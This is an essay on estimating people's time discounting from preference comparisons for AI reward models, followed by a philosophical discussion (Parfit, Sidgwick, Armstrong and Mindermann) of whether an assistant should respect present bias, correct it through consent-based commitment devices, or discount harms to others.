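Randomised delays are the easiest to add to existing training, because developers already collect comparisons and would only need to change the questions. The next three designs use real behaviour, so people are less likely to ignore the dates, but each change affects a whole product and may give only one or two useful contrasts. Following one person through several environments provides the most information about rewards but requires the most effort from that person. Developers could also combine designs, for example by estimating γ from comparisons and then checking whether the estimate predicts how learners respond to an announced certificate.

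### Collecting the data, in order

1. Write down which decisions the estimate will inform. A γ for a health planner should come from questions about health and effort over months or years, not from questions about money next week.

2. Choose one perspective and put it in the question: "Which would you choose for yourself?" or "Which would this user choose?" If both matter, assign them to raters at random and analyse them separately.

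3. Pick pairs of outcomes that make sense at any date and about which people have clear preferences. A pilot with a few hundred immediate comparisons will show which pairs have log-odds of around 1 to 2.

4. Assign the delay at random and change nothing else in the question. Use at least three delays, including zero, and cover the range that the system will plan over. Tell raters to treat both outcomes as guaranteed.

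5. Add an immediate bonus to a random half of the questions at each delay, or include comparisons between chances, so that the noise can be checked.

6. Ask a few raters afterwards when each outcome would have arrived and how likely they thought it was. If many don't remember the date, rewrite the question before collecting more data.

7. Calculate the sample size from the pilot, allowing for repeated answers from the same rater. Decide in advance how precise the weight has to be at the longest delay that matters.

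8. Estimate the ratio of log-odds at each delay before training a reward model. A large neural network fitted to everything at once could absorb the effect of delay into the rewards. Look for groups of raters with different weights as well, since averaging them can imitate present bias.

9. Keep one delay out of the estimation and predict the choices at that delay. If γ comes from 0, 12 and 24 months, for instance, it should predict the answers at 6 months. A failure means that the discounting formula, the equal-noise assumption or the raters' understanding of the dates is wrong.

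10. Where the outcomes are real, ask the same people again once they have arrived. Store these ratings separately from the earlier ones, with the date of each, so that a later analyst can tell a change of mind from a difference in delay.

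## Which time preferences an AI should act on

Even if an assistant has learned a person's rewards, β and γ exactly, it still has to decide which of them to plan with. Suppose a person with a β of 0.5 and a γ of 0.95 could make an effort of 16 now for a benefit of 30 next period. Today they value this at −16 + 0.5 × 0.95 × 30 = −1.75, so they decline. Without the present bias, they would value it at −16 + 0.95 × 30 = +12.5. Even with the bias, they would have favoured it a period earlier, because β would have applied equally to the effort and the benefit.

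If discounting is one of this person's values, like a taste for quiet evenings, the assistant should leave them alone. If it is a mistake they make in pursuing their values, the assistant could help by getting them to make the effort. Estimating β more accurately won't show which is true, because β is 0.5 in both cases.

### Why behaviour can't separate values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Watching the person in more environments, which helps when only the rewards are unknown, doesn't help here.

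When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. In the example, the sensible explanation has rewards of −16 and 30 and a planner that gives the future too little weight. These also fit:

- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do, and always picks the highest immediate reward.
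- The person wants nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The rewards are +16 and −30, and the person picks whichever option is worse for them, with the same discounting as before.

An explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The first two explanations in the list add almost nothing to that description, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation with reversed rewards is the sensible one with two minus signs added, so it is hardly any longer, but an assistant that accepted it would try to keep the person from getting the benefit.

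Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the trivial ones, since it must specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. This argument is informal, and program length depends somewhat on the programming language. But the reversed rewards are enough to show that the assistant can't identify what a person wants by choosing the simplest explanation. It also needs assumptions about which rewards are likely or what counts as reasonable planning, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. It can't get these from observation alone. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

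The standard model of choice assumes that people tend to choose what they value more. This rules out the absurd explanations but leaves open whether β and γ are part of what people value. The table shows what each of the main positions adds to this assumption, and how much the effort is worth under that position if the benefit comes next period or in 20 periods.

| Position | Normative assumption | Benefit next period | Benefit in 20 periods |
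|---|---|---|---|
| Respect today's discounting | β and γ are both values | −1.75 | −10.62 |
| Correct present bias | γ is a value and β is an error | +12.5 | −5.25 |
| Reject pure time preference | β and γ are both errors | +14 | +14 |
| Follow reflection | Values are what the person endorses under stated conditions | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer |

Correcting present bias and rejecting all time preference give the same advice until the benefit is 13 periods away. From then on, discounting by γ alone makes a benefit of 30 worth less than 16.

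### Taking people as they are

One reason for an assistant to respect a person's current discounting is that people have authority over their own lives. An assistant that overrules them may also have mistaken a shortage of cash or a false belief for present bias. And the person may know something now that they didn't know when they made the plan. Someone who signs up the night before for a 6 a.m. run, for example, may not appreciate how unpleasant the cold and dark will be.

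The usual reply is that people can choose badly. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Studying Optimal Paternalism, Illustrated by a Model of Sin Taxes*, write that economists deserve to be ignored if they insist that becoming a heroin addict must be optimal for anyone who does it. Heroin addiction is an extreme case and not much like skipping a run. A more general problem is that this person has made two conflicting choices, one in advance and one on the day, so an assistant that respects their choices still has to pick one.

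### Should the date matter at all?

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907) that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now", and found this as self-evident as an axiom of mathematics. His principle allows someone to prefer a present good because it is more certain, or to care more about a week in ten years' time because they will be better able to enjoy it. It rules out only preferences based on the date itself. Frank Ramsey, who blamed discounting on a weak imagination, and John Rawls took much the same view.

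One could agree with Sidgwick that a date is no reason to prefer anything, but deny that such a preference is irrational. Someone may pick a blue mug over an otherwise identical green one for no reason, and we wouldn't usually call that a mistake. The comparison works less well when the preference is expensive, because paying a lot more for the blue mug would at least need explaining.

Derek Parfit offered a better defence in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that psychological connectedness is one of the things that give people a special reason to care about their own future. It consists of the direct links of memory, intention, belief and character between a person now and the same person later. A person has far fewer of these links to their self in forty years than to their self tomorrow, so it can be rational to care less about the distant future.

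There is some evidence that people do discount in this way. In *Psychological connectedness and intertemporal choice*, participants who felt a stronger connection between two parts of their lives discounted money and good days at work less over the time between those parts, though this doesn't show that they were right to do so.

Even if Parfit is right, his argument doesn't support most of the discounting that researchers measure. Parfit notes that a discount rate based on psychological connectedness will seldom apply to the near future, since a person is nearly as connected to themselves next month as tomorrow. The argument therefore can't justify a β of 0.5. Nor can it justify a γ of 0.95 per week, which compounds to 0.07 over a year, because few people lose 93 percent of their psychological connections in a year. A γ of 0.95 per year is easier to defend.

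*Rationality and Future Discounting* (Ahmed, 2018) raises the further problem that different connections fade at different speeds. Suppose half of someone's connections have a 50 percent chance of surviving each year and the other half a 90 percent chance. After one year 70 percent remain, and after two years 53 percent. The first year of delay then cuts a reward's value by 30 percent and the second by 24 percent, so the discounting isn't exponential and the person can change their mind merely because time passes.

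Such a person can make trades that leave them worse off. In Ahmed's example, Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she cares almost as much about Thursday as about Wednesday, so she gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday. On Tuesday, she cares much more about Wednesday, so she gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday. She ends up with 50 on each day instead of 60.

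This is a good reason to be suspicious of discounting that isn't exponential, including present bias. But the example uses far steeper discounting than fading connections would produce, and it requires someone to offer Alice those trades. The argument also gives no reason to doubt a constant γ, however low.

Parfit argues that great imprudence is morally wrong even when it isn't irrational, which strengthens the case for stopping it, by force if necessary. His example is a boy who starts smoking, knowing and hardly caring that it may give him a painful death fifty years later. Parfit compares the boy's future self to future generations, who also have no vote. He accepts two old objections to intervening, that people do better to learn from their own mistakes and that outsiders find it harder to tell what is a mistake. Both seem especially strong against intervention by an assistant that knows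 someone mainly from an exercise log.

### Siding with the long-run self

Many economists take a middle position, the long-run standard, which keeps γ and sets β to 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin treat the preference for immediate gratification as an error when they judge whether people are better off. Their *Optimal sin taxes* (2006) applies this to unhealthy foods that people may eat too much of "by their own reckoning". The best argument for the long-run standard is that it is the person's own, since the person in the example would have agreed at any earlier date to the effort that the assistant books.

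Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, doubt that we should favour the choice someone makes in advance just because it is free of temptation. The person may be over-intellectualising, and perhaps people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them. Their choices alone can't show whether the later choice reflects temptation or a better appreciation of the reward. Asking them which choice should count doesn't help either, because they have to answer in advance, when they are again judging the reward from a distance.

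Perhaps an AI should act on a person's long-run view because the person holds it at every date except one. Bernheim and Rangel reply that which view the person holds more often depends on how we count. People may face far more decisions about what to do now than about what to do next month, which would make the short-run view more common. And even a view the person rarely holds may be the best informed.

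Bernheim and Rangel's standard ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. In the example, the person chooses the effort in advance and rest on the day, so neither option ranks above the other. The standard never overrules anyone, but it gives an assistant no advice when a person's choices conflict. Bernheim and Rangel allow exceptions for choices based on a misunderstanding, such as when American visitors to Britain look the wrong way before stepping into the road. Stepping in front of a car by mistake doesn't show that they want to be hit.

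They also find a partial defence of the long-run standard. If we consider only choices that settle everything at once, not those made in stages, the best way to spread a budget over time is the one the person prefers at the first moment. When that moment is short, this is nearly the same as setting β to 1. But the first moment is special partly because no experiment can show how people would choose about their own past.

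On balance, the case for treating β as an error is stronger than the case for treating γ as one. People reject their own present bias at other times, but someone with a constant γ never rejects their discounting, so calling γ an error relies entirely on an outside principle such as Sidgwick's.

The long-run standard also requires telling β and γ apart, which is often hard to do from behaviour. If this person in fact has a β of 1 and a γ of 0.475, the effort is worth −1.75 by the long-run standard too.

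### Asking the person to reflect

An assistant could ask the person which standard they endorse after thinking it over, instead of choosing one for them. The person then makes the final decision, and different people can give different answers. Someone might decide that their reluctance to run is a weakness but that their lack of interest in life after 80 is a considered view.

Reflection doesn't always produce a stable answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they tend to overlook their own biases. In one experiment they describe, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. An assistant that chooses when to ask, how to word the question and which arguments to present may therefore determine the answer.

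Reflection can still be useful. An assistant can ask the person on different days, put the questions in different orders, and describe the effort as vividly as the benefit. An answer that stays the same throughout is probably worth following. If the answer keeps changing, the person has no settled view, and the assistant has little reason to act against what they want today.

### What an assistant would do in the example

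An assistant that respected today's discounting would leave the evening free. One that corrected present bias or rejected time preference would book the session and encourage the person to go. But judging that something is good for someone does not by itself give the assistant permission to force it on them, and here it has an alternative to force.

One period earlier, the session is worth 0.5 × 0.95 × 12.5, or 5.94, to the person. At that point, the assistant could offer them a deposit that is refunded if they go. If staying at home and losing the deposit would be worth −2 to them on the day, they would go, because going is worth −1.75. *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, by O'Donoghue and Rabin, discusses a similar idea called "sin licenses", which get people to decide in advance how much of an unhealthy product they will consume.

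An offer like this also protects the person from the assistant's mistakes. If they really have a β of 1 and a γ of 0.475, the session is worth −0.83 to them in advance, so they would refuse the deposit and lose nothing. Overriding their choice would make them do something they never wanted. Naive people would also refuse, since they expect to go anyway. The assistant could show them how many of their last ten planned sessions they attended, which corrects a belief without taking a position on time preference.

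Offering the deposit in advance isn't neutral, because it favours the preference the person holds at that point. The offer also works only for present bias. If the benefit is 20 periods away, the person opposes the effort even in advance and would turn the deposit down. An assistant that rejected all time preference could then only argue with them or override them. The person can consent to having present bias corrected, which is a practical reason to prefer correcting only that.

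The assistant must also decide what to do if the person asks for the deposit back on the day. If it always agrees, the commitment is worthless. Parfit observes that most of us think people can release others from promises made to them when nothing clouds their judgement. Cases of addiction, extreme stress or temptation like that of Odysseus by the Sirens are different. A delay could distinguish temptation from a change of goals fairly well. If a request to cancel takes effect only from the next period, someone who is merely tempted today has no reason to make one, because next period's session still looks worthwhile. Someone whose goals have changed can leave after one more session. People who are ill or facing an emergency would need to be able to cancel immediately.

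Parfit also describes a harder case, in which a young Russian socialist arranges to give away the land he will inherit and makes his wife promise never to let him revoke the gift, even if he begs. In middle age, he asks her to let him revoke it. His judgement is sound, but he has lost his ideals, and Parfit thinks she might reasonably feel bound to the young man she married. An assistant should probably avoid commitments on this scale, since neither β nor γ determines whether it should obey the person's earlier or later self.

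### Effects on other people

All of these arguments concern a person's own future, so they give little support to discounting what happens to anyone else. A smoker can perhaps claim a right to neglect their own lungs, but not their neighbour's. Fading psychological connections don't support such discounting either, because how closely I am connected to my future self doesn't affect how much someone else's pain will hurt them.

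Sidgwick held that, "from a universal point of view", the value of a person's happiness can't depend on when they live, although effects on later people may be less certain. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit asks how much weight we should give to deaths that escaped radiation might cause long after an energy decision. With a discount factor γ of 0.95 a year, one death today would count for as much as 169 deaths a century from now.

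In *An attack on the social discount rate*, Parfit (1981) considers the usual justifications for discounting later effects, including uncertainty, the returns on investing money now, the greater wealth of later generations and our special ties to people close to us. He finds that none of them provides a consistent moral basis for it. Some are good reasons to give a particular effect less weight, but an assistant should then account for that reason directly. For instance, a later harm may be less likely, but if it is certain, the assistant should not discount it for uncertainty.

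In *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, Mogensen says that moral philosophers broadly agree that the pure discount rate for society should be zero, but suggests that they may have neglected agent-relative reasons, such as the special concern people may have for those closest to them. Parfit had objected that such concern gives no reason to discount grave harms.

Ramsey may have applied different discount rates to personal and public decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) contrast a private talk he gave with his 1928 paper on how much a nation should save. One explanation they report is that the talk expressed his personal discount rate, while the paper was about the public one.

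An assistant should therefore discount effects on its user separately from effects on other people. Suppose an action would bring the user a benefit of 10 today but would certainly cause a harm of 100 to someone else in 50 years. At the user's γ of 0.95 a year, that harm shrinks to 7.7, and the action looks worthwhile. Even if the estimate of γ is accurate, it describes how the user weighs their own life, and the other person never agreed to it.
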